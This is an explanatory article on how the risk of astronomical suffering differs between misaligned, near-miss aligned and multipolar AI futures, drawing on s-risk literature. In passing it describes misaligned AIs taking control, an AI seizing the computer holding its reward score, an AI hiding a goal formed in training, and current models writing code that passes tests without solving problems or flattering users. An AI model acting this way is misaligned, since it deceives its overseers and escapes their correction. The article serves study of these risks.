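# How the risk of astronomical suffering differs between misaligned, aligned and multipolar AI futures

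## What is being compared and how suffering risk is measured

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future that contains suffering on a cosmic scale. The idea developed alongside the better-known idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Most writing on existential risk from AI has treated human extinction as the worst case. A small group of researchers, many of them connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, argues that some outcomes would be worse than extinction and that advanced AI could bring them about. That AI might have escaped human control, but it might also do exactly what its owners want, or be one of many that compete or fight. The literature contains many arguments about how much suffering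 each of these futures would involve, but very few numerical estimates.

### Two definitions

Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, defined s-risks using two measures that Bostrom had used to sort risks. Scope is the number of individuals an event affects, and severity is how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. An s-risk is about as severe as factory farming but far larger in scope, with severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, used almost the same words. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, excludes even present-day animal farming, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several factors of ten.

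Read literally, though, this definition includes odd cases, such as a galaxy-wide civilization where nearly everyone is happy and gets an occasional headache. With enough inhabitants, the headaches would add up to more pain than there has ever been on Earth. Calling that future an s-risk suggests that someone ought to prevent the whole civilization. The word "severe" in the original wording would exclude headaches, but later descriptions can easily omit it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, refers only to astronomical amounts of suffering that could vastly exceed all suffering in human history.

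Lukas Gloor and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk changed the definition after hearing repeatedly that people found this implication, which they had never intended, off-putting. They also thought that s-risks as a class would start to look unimportant if the label covered things that even people devoted to reducing suffering would not bother to work on. The revised text of *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) requires the suffering to be "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected future suffering is the probability-weighted average across all possible futures, counting only suffering that present or future agents from Earth could influence. The headaches are negligible compared with that average. Under this wording, a large amount of happiness elsewhere does not cancel an s-risk. The article gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy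 beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones, which is still an s-risk even though only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

Under the newer definition, whether a disaster counts as an s-risk depends on how likely one thinks some other, much larger disaster is. If the larger one comes to seem more likely, the smaller one can stop being an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. This is tolerable, maybe even right, for deciding what deserves effort. The older definition works better for comparing futures, as long as it keeps the word "severe", because its threshold is the same in every future.

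Neither version requires suffering to outweigh happiness. Sotala and Gloor use a separate term, "net suffering outcome", for a time when more people lead mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. If this is true across everyone who will ever live, they call it a "pan-generational net suffering outcome".

### Numbers of minds and lengths of time

Space settlement and computing could make suffering possible on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that up to 10^25 minds could exist around a single star and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a million of the minds around one such star had a hellish life, there would be 10^19 such lives, a hundred million times the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. Figures this large assume digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, and they imply suffering only if digital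 minds can feel. Arguments about astronomical suffering from AI mostly assume that some of them can. Without that assumption, only humans and animals could suffer, and the possible scale would be vastly smaller.

Forecasts for the next few decades are much lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Even ten billion of them would be fifteen orders of magnitude fewer than the estimate for one star. The coming decades therefore affect s-risk mainly by determining what happens later.

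Lock-in happens when the world enters a state that then lasts for a very long time or forever. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains why AI is a likely cause. An AI that pursues some goal for its own sake will judge every plan by that goal, including plans to modify itself or build a successor. A successor with different goals would usually do worse at achieving the current goal, so the AI has a reason to keep its goals as they are. If the first AI that beats its rivals can also stop people from interfering, its goals could determine what happens from then on.

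Lock-in can greatly increase the total amount of suffering by making it last longer. The same misery kept up for a billion years instead of a century adds up to ten million times as much. Lock-in also removes the chance that a later generation notices the mistake and ends it. In Daniel's toy example, a superintelligent AI that shut itself down by default after a thousand years would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, but it would rule out long-lasting s-risks.

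### Accident, intent and nature

Baumann classifies the possible causes of astronomical suffering by mechanism. One is incidental suffering, a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The agent either does not care about the suffering or would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. Factory farming is the obvious precedent. A future agent might train digital minds with painful punishment signals if they learn faster that way, or run simulations full of sentient beings to predict a rival's actions.

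Agential suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, out of sadism, hatred, revenge or strategy. It includes the suffering caused when one side in a war carries out a threat, even if nobody on that side enjoys it. Natural suffering happens without any powerful agent, as hunger, disease and predation do among wild animals. Suffering is incidental rather than natural if such an agent caused the conditions that led to it. The suffering of animals on a distant planet would therefore be natural if they evolved there but incidental if settlers brought them.

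Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, since nothing so far suggests that the universe is full of wild animals. They matter to a comparison of AI futures mostly because a civilization able to relieve suffering on other planets might not do so. DiGiovanni lists the likely reasons as indifference, other priorities, or fear of making matters worse.

Agential suffering is less probable than incidental suffering but potentially much larger in scale. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and Daniel thinks that evil intent is only a tiny part of the concern, with accidents and conflicts being more plausible routes. But an agent that does want suffering, and has the power to produce it, can devote its resources to producing more, whereas an indifferent agent causes only as much as its other projects involve. Baumann cautions that the known examples of s-risks may be a small fraction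 of the total, with the rest coming from mechanisms nobody has yet imagined.

### Six futures

The other way to divide the future is by who controls it. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It may be an indifferent optimizer, whose goals have nothing to do with minds or their welfare, such as an AI that only maximizes paperclips. Or it may be a near miss, whose goals are close to human values but differ in a way that could be disastrous. DiGiovanni argues that most possible goals ignore suffering, while a training process that almost succeeds produces an AI for which suffering is highly relevant. An error in that process could lead the AI to increase suffering. Misalignment alone does not amount to an s-risk. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* gives two misaligned outcomes without immense suffering, one in which the AI wipes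 out humanity and another in which it keeps people as pets.

An aligned AI carries out the wishes of its principal, the person, group or institution it serves, but calling an AI aligned doesn't specify who that principal is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. For s-risk, the important difference is whether the AI serves a whole society or a ruler. If it serves a society, the danger comes from common values, such as widespread unconcern about animals, which the AI would put into effect on a much larger scale. If it serves a ruler, the danger comes from that person's character and the absence of anyone who could refuse their demands. DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient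 nor necessary for preventing s-risks.

In a multipolar outcome, several actors, human or AI, have comparable power and none rules the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that peaceful competition between such actors tends to shift influence toward whichever of them put gaining power first, and that this could end in catastrophe even with aligned AI. The actors may instead threaten and fight each other. Daniel points out that agents in conflict over resources can end up causing suffering that they all dislike.

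*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* divides AI futures differently, into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. It has no separate category for multipolar futures, and conflict appears within the categories it does have. A separate category is useful because pressure from rivals can produce an outcome that no participant would choose alone.

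The six futures overlap unless they are sorted in a fixed order, since misaligned AIs could well be among the competitors in a multipolar world. A workable rule is to ask first whether the world ends up with a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. If there is none, the future is multipolar, whatever goals the various AIs have. A future with a singleton is misaligned or aligned depending on the singleton's goals. The rule looks at how the world ends up because a multipolar period might last ten years and then give way to one victor, and the arrangement that gets locked in matters most for s-risk. Some futures, such as a collapse before anyone builds powerful AI, fit nowhere else and need a remainder category.

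### Adding up the risk

Once the futures no longer overlap, the total risk is a sum. For each future F, take the probability that it comes about, multiply it by the conditional suffering risk (the probability of an s-risk given that this future has come about), and add up the results:

P(s-risk) = Σ P(F) × P(s-risk | F)

Expected suffering needs one more factor, A(F), the average amount of suffering in those versions of the future that do turn into s-risks:

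Expected suffering from s-risks = Σ P(F) × P(s-risk | F) × A(F)

The extra factor can reverse a ranking. The numbers below are invented, and one unit of suffering stands for some amount clearly above the s-risk threshold.

| Future | Probability of the future | Conditional suffering risk | Probability of an s-risk by this route | Amount if it happens | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
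| Indifferent optimizer | 30% | 20% | 6% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Near miss | 2% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| All other futures | 68% | 1% | 0.68% | 1 | 0.007 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.68% | | about 1.07 |

Here the indifferent optimizer is six times as likely as the near miss to be the route to an s-risk, but the near miss accounts for about 94% of the expected suffering. That share depends on the 100 in the fifth column. If a near miss were only six times as bad, the two would be equal in expected suffering, and at five times the indifferent optimizer would account for more. Nobody has measured that number or anything like it. Whether a writer can call one future "worse" than another therefore depends on which column the claim refers to.

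*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) expresses expected suffering as an integral of the amount of suffering over all possible futures, weighted by probability. One can then ask what share of the total comes from, say, the worst 1% of futures. The essay's "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that a small share of very bad outcomes accounts for most of the expected suffering. If it is true, the probability of crossing the s-risk threshold is a poor guide to expected suffering, because most of it comes from outcomes far beyond that threshold.

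The conditional suffering risk combines many possible routes. The Center on Long-Term Risk stresses that each scenario may be improbable while the chance that at least one happens is fairly high. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. This estimate is useful only if the routes are independent and 2% is a sensible figure for each, and there is no track record to check either assumption against. DiGiovanni cites the lack of direct evidence as a general reason to think s-risks very improbable, and adds that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering.

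Most published claims about the overall likelihood of s-risks are comparisons without figures; Brian Tomasik's numerical comparison of AI futures is a rare exception. In 2017 Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than AI-caused extinction, and Sotala and Gloor called the two comparable in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni later wrote that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. All three claims can be true if most s-risks are not far above the threshold and the worst ones are rare. In that case, the expected suffering depends on how much worse the rare ones are, which is unknown.

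## An AI with goals unrelated to human values takes control

The standard example of an indifferent optimizer is the paperclip maximizer, which comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that it would make itself more intelligent only because intelligence helps it produce paperclips, and that it might eventually turn the Earth and then more and more of space into factories.

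A modest goal would not necessarily prevent this. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still use more sensors and computers to become slightly more certain that there are ten. Because it has no other goal, it always gains more from checking again than from stopping, so even this AI has a use for the whole planet.

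### Ending suffering by ending life

There is a simple argument that suffering would stop if such an AI defeated every rival and became a singleton. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes this as the popular picture. On this view, the AI would kill all biological life on Earth, including everything that can now suffer, from people to farmed and wild animals. If it mined other inhabited planets, suffering would end there too, and the paperclips it made would feel nothing. This would be a catastrophe for everyone who wanted to live, but there would be almost no suffering afterward.

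This is probably right about biological life, apart from any specimens the AI keeps for study. But the AI would have to create workers to build and repair factories, do science and make plans, and these workers might be digital minds. Sotala and Gloor name three ways a superintelligence could cause suffering. It could build workers or internal processes that suffer, mistreat minds inside its simulations, or pursue a flawed version of human values. The third is a near miss, but the first two require only that the AI is indifferent to suffering.

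The paperclip maximizer is the extreme case of indifference because it gives no weight to any mind, but an AI can also be partly indifferent. Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI that cares only about humans, and one that follows classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most happiness minus suffering. The utilitarian AI might accept an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It would then send out robots that suffer if designing painless ones took longer.

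### Workers that feel something like pain

Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011 for processes that do a job inside a larger system, as a subroutine does in a program, and may suffer while doing it. The phrase can cover a robot laying foundations on another planet or a small piece of software competing for computing time. For such processes to add up to an s-risk, they must be sentient, their suffering must be severe, and the AI must have no more efficient way to do the same work without suffering.

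The main evidence that robots built by an AI could be sentient comes from animals. Pain guides behavior, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of feeling it. Sotala and Gloor infer that pain might be the simplest solution to the problem it solves, in which case an AI building robots could arrive at it too. Tomasik thinks that a robot navigating an unfamiliar place and avoiding damage would plausibly have something like stress or fear. Its designer could switch off the fear whenever the robot had to sacrifice itself, but the robot might still find it distressing to fail at its task. The inference from animals is suggestive but not strong, because an engineer doesn't have to build on existing nervous systems as evolution did.

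How much suffering such an AI could cause depends heavily on how simple a suffering process can be. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed four necessary conditions: the system is conscious, it experiences the suffering as its own, the experience feels bad, and the system cannot doubt that it feels bad. Tomasik rejects this list as too narrow in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argues that a depressed person can feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as a personal experience. He would extend some moral concern even to simple programs in which a signal produces avoidance.

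If Metzinger is right, only fairly sophisticated workers could suffer, and the AI might need few of them, whereas Tomasik's view implies that almost any large computing project would contain suffering of some kind. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, Tomasik suggests that total computation might then predict future suffering better than how humanely a civilization treats its more complex minds. But he is undecided about how much such simple processes matter, and a vast number of faint aversions may be no more of an s-risk than the galaxy of headaches.

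Even a fully sentient worker need not be unhappy. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between good and better states. Tomasik's dialogue applies this idea to teams of digital researchers, which could be rewarded for each discovery with either a burst of pleasure or a pause in constant discomfort. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, suggests that both designs could work. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which behavior is best. A worker whose rewards run from −10 to 0 should therefore learn to act just like one whose rewards run from 0 to 10, though nobody knows whether their experiences would feel different.

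There are other reasons to expect painless designs. People dislike effort because their ancestors needed to save energy, but a robot built for one job could be designed to like that job. Tomasik expects it to feel at most mild unpleasantness when it wastes its battery. The Alignment Forum's entry on mind crime raises the possibility that the most efficient internal processes would be sentient but have no capacity for pleasure or pain. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), Sotala pointed to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognize pain but do not mind it. This shows that a brain can register damage without suffering, though the condition can result from brain injury and is not a proven design for a worker.

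Sotala and Gloor also give a reason for pessimism, based on a psychological theory of what emotions are for. In this theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape or attack, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, through which an individual builds up skills, friendships and possessions. An AI running a command economy might have plenty of use for the specific responses but little for workers who accumulate resources of their own, in which case its workers would have negative emotions without positive ones.

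Carl Shulman, who gave Tomasik the idea that subroutines might matter morally, replied to the dialogue that there can be happy subroutines too. That matters to anyone who weighs happiness against suffering, though it would not cancel an s-risk. The paperclip maximizer is worrying because a tiny difference in efficiency would be enough to decide whether its subroutines suffer. It would use a painful design everywhere if that saved a trillionth of the energy, or a painless one if that did, and nobody yet knows which would use less.

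### Schneider's case for an unconscious AI

The workers might not feel anything. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, Schneider (2016) argues that a superintelligence might drop consciousness because it is inefficient. In humans, consciousness goes along with learning something new, which takes attention and deliberate focus. Experienced drivers don't need that focus on a familiar road. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might have nothing new to learn and no need to focus.

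Schneider adds that machine consciousness may never appear unless somebody deliberately engineers it, perhaps because silicon cannot support it or because sophisticated information processing is not enough. Companies might also avoid building conscious robots for fear of a scandal about slavery. That fear would not deter a paperclip maximizer designing its own workers, so only the technical arguments apply to it.

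Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, replies that there is no limit to how hard new problems can get. Mathematics alone supplies endless problems, and an AI with superintelligent rivals would always gain from outthinking them. A reader objected in a comment that the winning AI would have no rivals, because it would expand faster than anyone else and not tolerate competitors. Schwitzgebel answered that this might be true on Earth, but distant parts of a space-faring AI could not coordinate faster than light and might split into competing superintelligences.

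A true singleton would face little rivalry, though it might still prepare for aliens. Schwitzgebel's other reply does not depend on rivals. He argues that many theories associate consciousness with sharing information widely across a system, and that a large AI could hardly act coherently for long if its parts did not share information. This argument supports consciousness in the central AI more strongly than in billions of its robots.

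Tomasik rejects part of Schneider's argument because searching a huge database may resemble how a conscious brain uses many of its regions to answer a question. But he grants that paperclip factories might be monotonous. Setting them up on many different planets would take general intelligence. After that, simple machines could repeat fixed steps, with few accidents, no hunger and no predators, while a few intelligent supervisors watched over them. Nanotechnology might make even the factories unnecessary. The AI would presumably still use at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science and strategy.

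Even a few planets may be enough for an s-risk. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. At the estimated 10^25 minds per star, that much energy could run roughly 5 × 10^15 minds. If one in a hundred suffered severely, there would be 5 × 10^13 sufferers, about five hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived. Far more animals than humans have suffered, so one generation of these minds might fall short of an s-risk, but the AI could run them for billions of years. Monotonous factories would greatly reduce the suffering, but not necessarily to below the threshold for an s-risk. Schneider's argument could rule out an s-risk only if it also applied to the scientists and planners, whose work is dealing with what is new.

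### Simulated minds

Bostrom uses "mind crime" to mean the harm an AI does by mistreating minds within its own computations. It might simulate people to learn about human psychology and delete them afterward. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how many alien civilizations it should expect to meet, repeating the suffering of wild animals in the process. Sotala and Gloor also mention simulations used as threats, but an AI with sole control would have few targets to threaten. It would probably lose interest in human psychology once there were no humans left to predict or deceive, but it could need to know about aliens for much longer.

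This route requires that rough models of people are not good enough for the AI's purposes and that more detailed ones can feel. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares these models to models of an airplane. A crude model contains the plane's shape, mass and engine power. A model accurate enough for engineering has to calculate the flow of air over the wings, and as its predictions improve, the calculation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of a flight. Likewise, a model that predicts a person very well might involve something close enough to human thought to be conscious.

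The Alignment Forum's entry says an efficient model might avoid this by working with probabilities over many possible people, without computing any particular person. It adds that this may not be enough, because a model could treat some parts of a mind abstractly and still compute the rest in enough detail for consciousness. There could also be more models than real people, since an AI could consider many possible versions of each person.

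Tomasik doubts that an AI would have the resources to run the most accurate simulations. Unless there are shortcuts, simulating a physical process precisely takes more matter and energy than the process itself. A supercomputer has vastly more atoms than a protein, yet it simulates the protein's folding far more slowly than it happens in nature. An AI with billions of planets could therefore simulate at most billions of worlds in full detail. It might instead use coarser models, as ecologists do, or laboratory experiments that mimic conditions on other planets. Those experiments could themselves create animals that suffer, if the AI let them run long enough.

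Perfect simulations would take a great deal of computation, but a billion simulated worlds like the Earth, each with its own history of predation and disease, would still contain around a billion times as much suffering as the Earth has. More importantly, a simulated animal probably does not need to be accurate down to the atom to feel pain. The worst case would be simulations detailed enough for the animals to suffer but rough enough for the AI to run in huge numbers. Tomasik cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to predict some systems is to run through their steps. If ecosystems and brains are like this, the AI would have to simulate them in a lot of detail, but if their broad course depends mainly on things like climate and geography, it could leave out most of the animals.

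The AI also has a reason to stop at some point. It learns less from each simulation than from the one before, and it could use the computing power to make paperclips instead. The suffering caused by its research would then be temporary, unless new questions kept arising or the AI valued additional certainty as highly as the AI that makes ten paperclips does.

### Extreme projects, maximizers and minimizers

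An AI with a single goal might pursue long shots that people would consider crazy. In one of Tomasik's examples, it spends all its resources investigating whether physics would let it achieve astronomically more of its goal. Most such searches would be harmless, but a few might involve huge numbers of painful experiments.

The AI might also find a way to make the universe larger, make it last longer or fit far more computation into it. In Tomasik's invented scores, this is the largest single source of suffering from a paperclip maximizer, though nothing in known physics shows that it is possible. Even if it is, a new region full of paperclips would add suffering only if it also needed sentient workers or had developed life before the AI arrived. The score is high because a small chance is multiplied by an enormous amount of suffering, and anyone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller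 can reasonably ignore this possibility.

Whether the AI's goal is to increase or reduce something matters most for projects like these. A maximizer has a use for any extra space and matter. Tomasik's example of a minimizer is an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer. It would prefer a smaller universe, with fewer places where cancer could occur, and would have no product to manufacture in every galaxy. Tomasik concludes that if people do lose control of an AI, a minimizer would be vastly preferable.

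A minimizer, such as an AI that wants to eliminate cancer, could still do a lot of harm. To be sure that no cancer remained, it might search every planet within reach. This would require robots and perhaps simulations of where life arises. The minimizer would avoid most of the suffering from production and expansion but much less of the suffering from research. Tomasik guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers. A sophisticated AI may well have goals of both kinds, since animals with both pleasure and pain seem to do better than they would with either alone.

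### Neither empathy nor sadism

Human empathy developed because people raised children and needed the cooperation of their equals. This AI would not have evolved by raising children, and a singleton has no equals. In the interview, Sotala contrasted this with factory farming, which people tolerate but many also work hard to reform. Under an indifferent singleton there would be no such reformers, and a painful process would continue as long as it was useful. A human researcher might give an anesthetic even when the experiment works without one, but the AI would have no reason to.

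Tomasik notes that humans are more sadistic than most AIs would be, as well as more empathetic. A paperclip maximizer would not keep prisoners in order to punish them, fill a game with conscious victims, or create human-like minds for their own sake, some of which might live badly. If most suffering comes from useful processes that nobody bothers to make humane, the AI's lack of empathy makes this future worse than one that humans control. But its lack of sadism could make this future much better if rare cases of deliberate cruelty account for most suffering.

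### Random goals and trained goals

Plausibly, hardly any possible goals mention minds, and people sometimes conclude from this that an AI with a random goal would cause almost no suffering. If a goal's probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, and describing a suffering mind takes 200 bits, then a goal that includes such a description has a probability of around 1 in 10^60. The 200 is arbitrary, but any realistic figure gives a tiny probability. Tomasik similarly sees almost no chance that a literal paperclip maximizer would set out to create human-like minds and get them wrong.

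However, the calculation covers only suffering that is part of the AI's goal. An AI could also cause suffering through workers and simulations, which can be useful for almost any large project. How much they would suffer depends on how sentience works and which designs are efficient, whether the AI's goal involves paperclips, staples or prime numbers. If an AI's goals are random, it is therefore extremely unlikely to maximize suffering deliberately, but we can infer little from this about incidental suffering. Sotala said in the interview that it is impossible to give real probability estimates for such outcomes and would only call them plausible. If an indifferent singleton takes control, the risk of astronomical suffering could be very low or quite high, and no experiment has narrowed the range.

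A purely random goal also looks less likely than it did when Bostrom wrote about paperclips. It was natural then to imagine programmers writing a goal by hand, and a simple, pointless one would have been the easiest to write. Developers now train models on human writing and then reward them for doing tasks that people care about. When these models misbehave, they usually pursue something close to what the training rewarded. For example, they write code that passes a test without solving the problem, or tell users what they want to hear. A future misaligned AI could easily inherit such a goal. If its goal were human approval, it might have a use for people, or for imitations of them, and would count as a near miss.

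The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, makes a different objection. He argues that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something, and that stories about AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto machines. His objection applies to stories about power-hungry robots but not to the paperclip maximizer, which takes over because resources help with nearly any open-ended goal. Some readers of the guide replied that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and settle for results that were good enough. Tomasik also calls the paperclip maximizer almost certainly too simplistic. If they are right, this future is less likely, but their objections have no bearing on how much suffering it would contain if it happened.

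An AI trained on human material could still end up completely indifferent to human values. If it learned to care only about its score, it might seize control of the computer that stores the score once it was powerful enough, and set the score to the maximum. Storing that number takes almost no space, so the AI could use nearly all its other resources to protect it, including for any research and simulations that helped it predict threats more accurately.

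## An AI that comes close to human values but misses them

An AI that learns from human writing and approval may well end up as a near miss, with values close to human values but not quite the same, rather than as a paperclip maximizer. Tomasik writes in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering that it is plausible that many near-miss AIs would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, because some of them would create huge numbers of creatures like those that humans sympathize with. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or how much suffering it would involve.

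### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik calls his simplest example SignFlip. Suppose humanity has a single consistent set of values, and an AI contains a function V that describes them perfectly by giving every possible future a score. The programmers tell the AI to maximize V. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer and changes one bit, which puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI is as intelligent as before and understands human values just as well, but it now maximizes −V, which is the same as minimizing V. It looks for the future with the lowest score, which is by definition the worst possible future according to those values, and spreads it through every galaxy it can reach.

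Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays. A programmer might also get a sign wrong, as physics students often do, but sanity checks could catch the mistake, and several teams could write V independently and compare their versions. Still, people do make errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or a meaningless one would have kept the hackers out.

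In the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so the brains it builds are a bit abnormal. They may have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, but the AI keeps making more of them because they are happy by its own standard. This suffering is incidental, and Tomasik expects it to be vastly less dense than in SignFlip, where the AI seeks the worst possible experiences. He considers MisconfiguredMinds slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple.

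A mistake like this could be hard to notice. If a worker driven by pleasure behaves just like one driven by relief from pain, an AI that learned about happiness from what people say and do could build minds that act happy but are not. People have not worked out how to tell the difference either, so they might be unable to correct the AI even if it asked them to check.

Human kindness can already cause harm in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals out of compassion and release them. Tomasik quotes reports that this has created a trade in which hunters trap animals for release, keep them in appalling conditions and often trap them again afterward.

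The two examples have different implications for anyone trying to spread their values. In SignFlip, the more exactly people describe what they care about, the worse the result. If campaigners had persuaded everyone that insects matter, the reversed AI would torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches as well. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals could do harm by making the AI build more minds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude estimate the AI could run 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Someone who values a cow more than 1/28 as much as a human would then think the version filled with cows contained more suffering.

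No moral view is safest against both MisconfiguredMinds and a reversal of the AI's values. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would not ask for a universe full of happy minds and so would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. But reversing that view produces an AI that maximizes suffering. A view on which only happiness counts is the safest to reverse, because the reversed AI would only remove happiness, but the unreversed view would readily lead to MisconfiguredMinds.

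### One chance in a million

Tomasik uses SignFlip to question whether people who want less suffering should try to give an AI that goal. Let 1 stand for the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe. He supposes that the default future would contain a millionth of this, or 10^-6. If the AI's designers specify a concern for suffering and everything goes well, they can prevent at most that millionth. If the sign flips, the AI creates the full amount. When p is the probability of a flip, the two options compare as follows:

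Expected suffering without the concern = 10^-6

Expected suffering with the concern = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The concern therefore does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. If p is one in 100,000, expected suffering is ten times the default, and if p is one in ten million, it is a tenth of the default. These figures assume that the concern eliminates all the default suffering when it works. If it eliminated only a tenth of that suffering, the threshold would fall to about one in ten million.

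The result depends on suffering being rare compared with how much there could be. Someone who wants more paperclips would lose little if a sign error reversed the AI's goal, because most futures contain hardly any paperclips for it to destroy. For someone who wants less suffering, an AI with the right goal could prevent only the comparatively small amount that would otherwise exist, while a reversed one could create an enormous amount.

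However, the millionth is only an illustration. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also treats a reversed AI as harmless unless somebody has specified a concern for suffering. An AI that learned its values from people would have learned that they hate pain, so reversing it would be terrible anyway, and only the additional suffering should count against specifying that concern. If a flip would produce nine-tenths of the maximum suffering even without the specified concern, the threshold rises tenfold, to one in 100,000.

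The probability of a flip also depends on what precautions people take against a sign error, and people who worry about suffering are the most likely to insist on them. Partly for this reason, Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who might research such questions. He is less sure about building that concern explicitly into an AI and has no overall verdict. Nobody can tell whether p would be one in a thousand or one in a billion for a system that doesn't exist yet, so the calculation mainly shows that a very small chance of SignFlip could matter.

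### More alignment work, different failures

Near-miss risk should rise and then fall as alignment research progresses. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the AI is something like a paperclip maximizer, with goals far from human values. With perfect research, its goals match human values, so near misses happen only between these extremes.

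A toy formula shows how the near-miss risk could rise and then fall as researchers solve more of the alignment problem. Suppose they have solved a share *a* of it, the AI's goals come near human values with probability *a*, and goals that come near still miss with probability 1 − *a*. The near-miss risk is then *a*(1 − *a*), which is 9% when a tenth of the problem is solved, 25% at half, 9% at nine-tenths and zero when all of it is solved. The real risk could peak at any point, and nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on.

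Tomasik's curve covers only near-miss risk, and he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than other AI futures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the most extreme agony, such as being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate such agony whenever doing so was useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create far less of it than an aligned AI would. But SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it could be so terrible that they dominate the comparison even at a very low probability.

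Michael St Jules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, raised the same worry with people working on AI safety. Their work makes extinction less likely, but some of the futures in which AI kills everyone would contain little suffering. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who noted that he had a conflict of interest, replied by comparing AI development to throwing a dart. The bullseye, an AI that tries to do what people want, scores very well. Other areas of the board represent AIs whose goals vaguely resemble what their programmers wanted, and some of these areas have hugely negative scores. A dart that misses the board, such as a paperclip maximizer, scores zero.

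If developers would otherwise build an AI with goals far from human values, improving alignment just enough to bring those goals close could be a disaster. Byrnes thinks developers will get close by default. In his view, everyone building an AI wants it to do what they want, including people who have never thought about long-term risks, and the obvious techniques are good enough to get its goals roughly right but not exactly right. Better alignment would then mostly bring the goals closer to exactly right. He added that this depends on the kind of AI. One that developed its own goal during training and hid it might want something as random as an all-white field of vision.

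Developments since 2021 support Byrnes's view of where the dart lands. Today's systems follow instructions in ordinary language, and Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. Byrnes's other assumption, that landing closer to the bullseye is safer, is harder to defend. St Jules objected that there is a continuum from random goals to human ones, and that whatever makes extra alignment dangerous at one end could also make it dangerous at the other. A more closely aligned AI may take more interest in sentience and create more sentient beings, and may give others more reason to fight it. SignFlip is a stronger counterexample because its values are exactly right except for the sign, so on Byrnes's dartboard it would be a tiny spot right beside the bullseye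 with the worst score of all.

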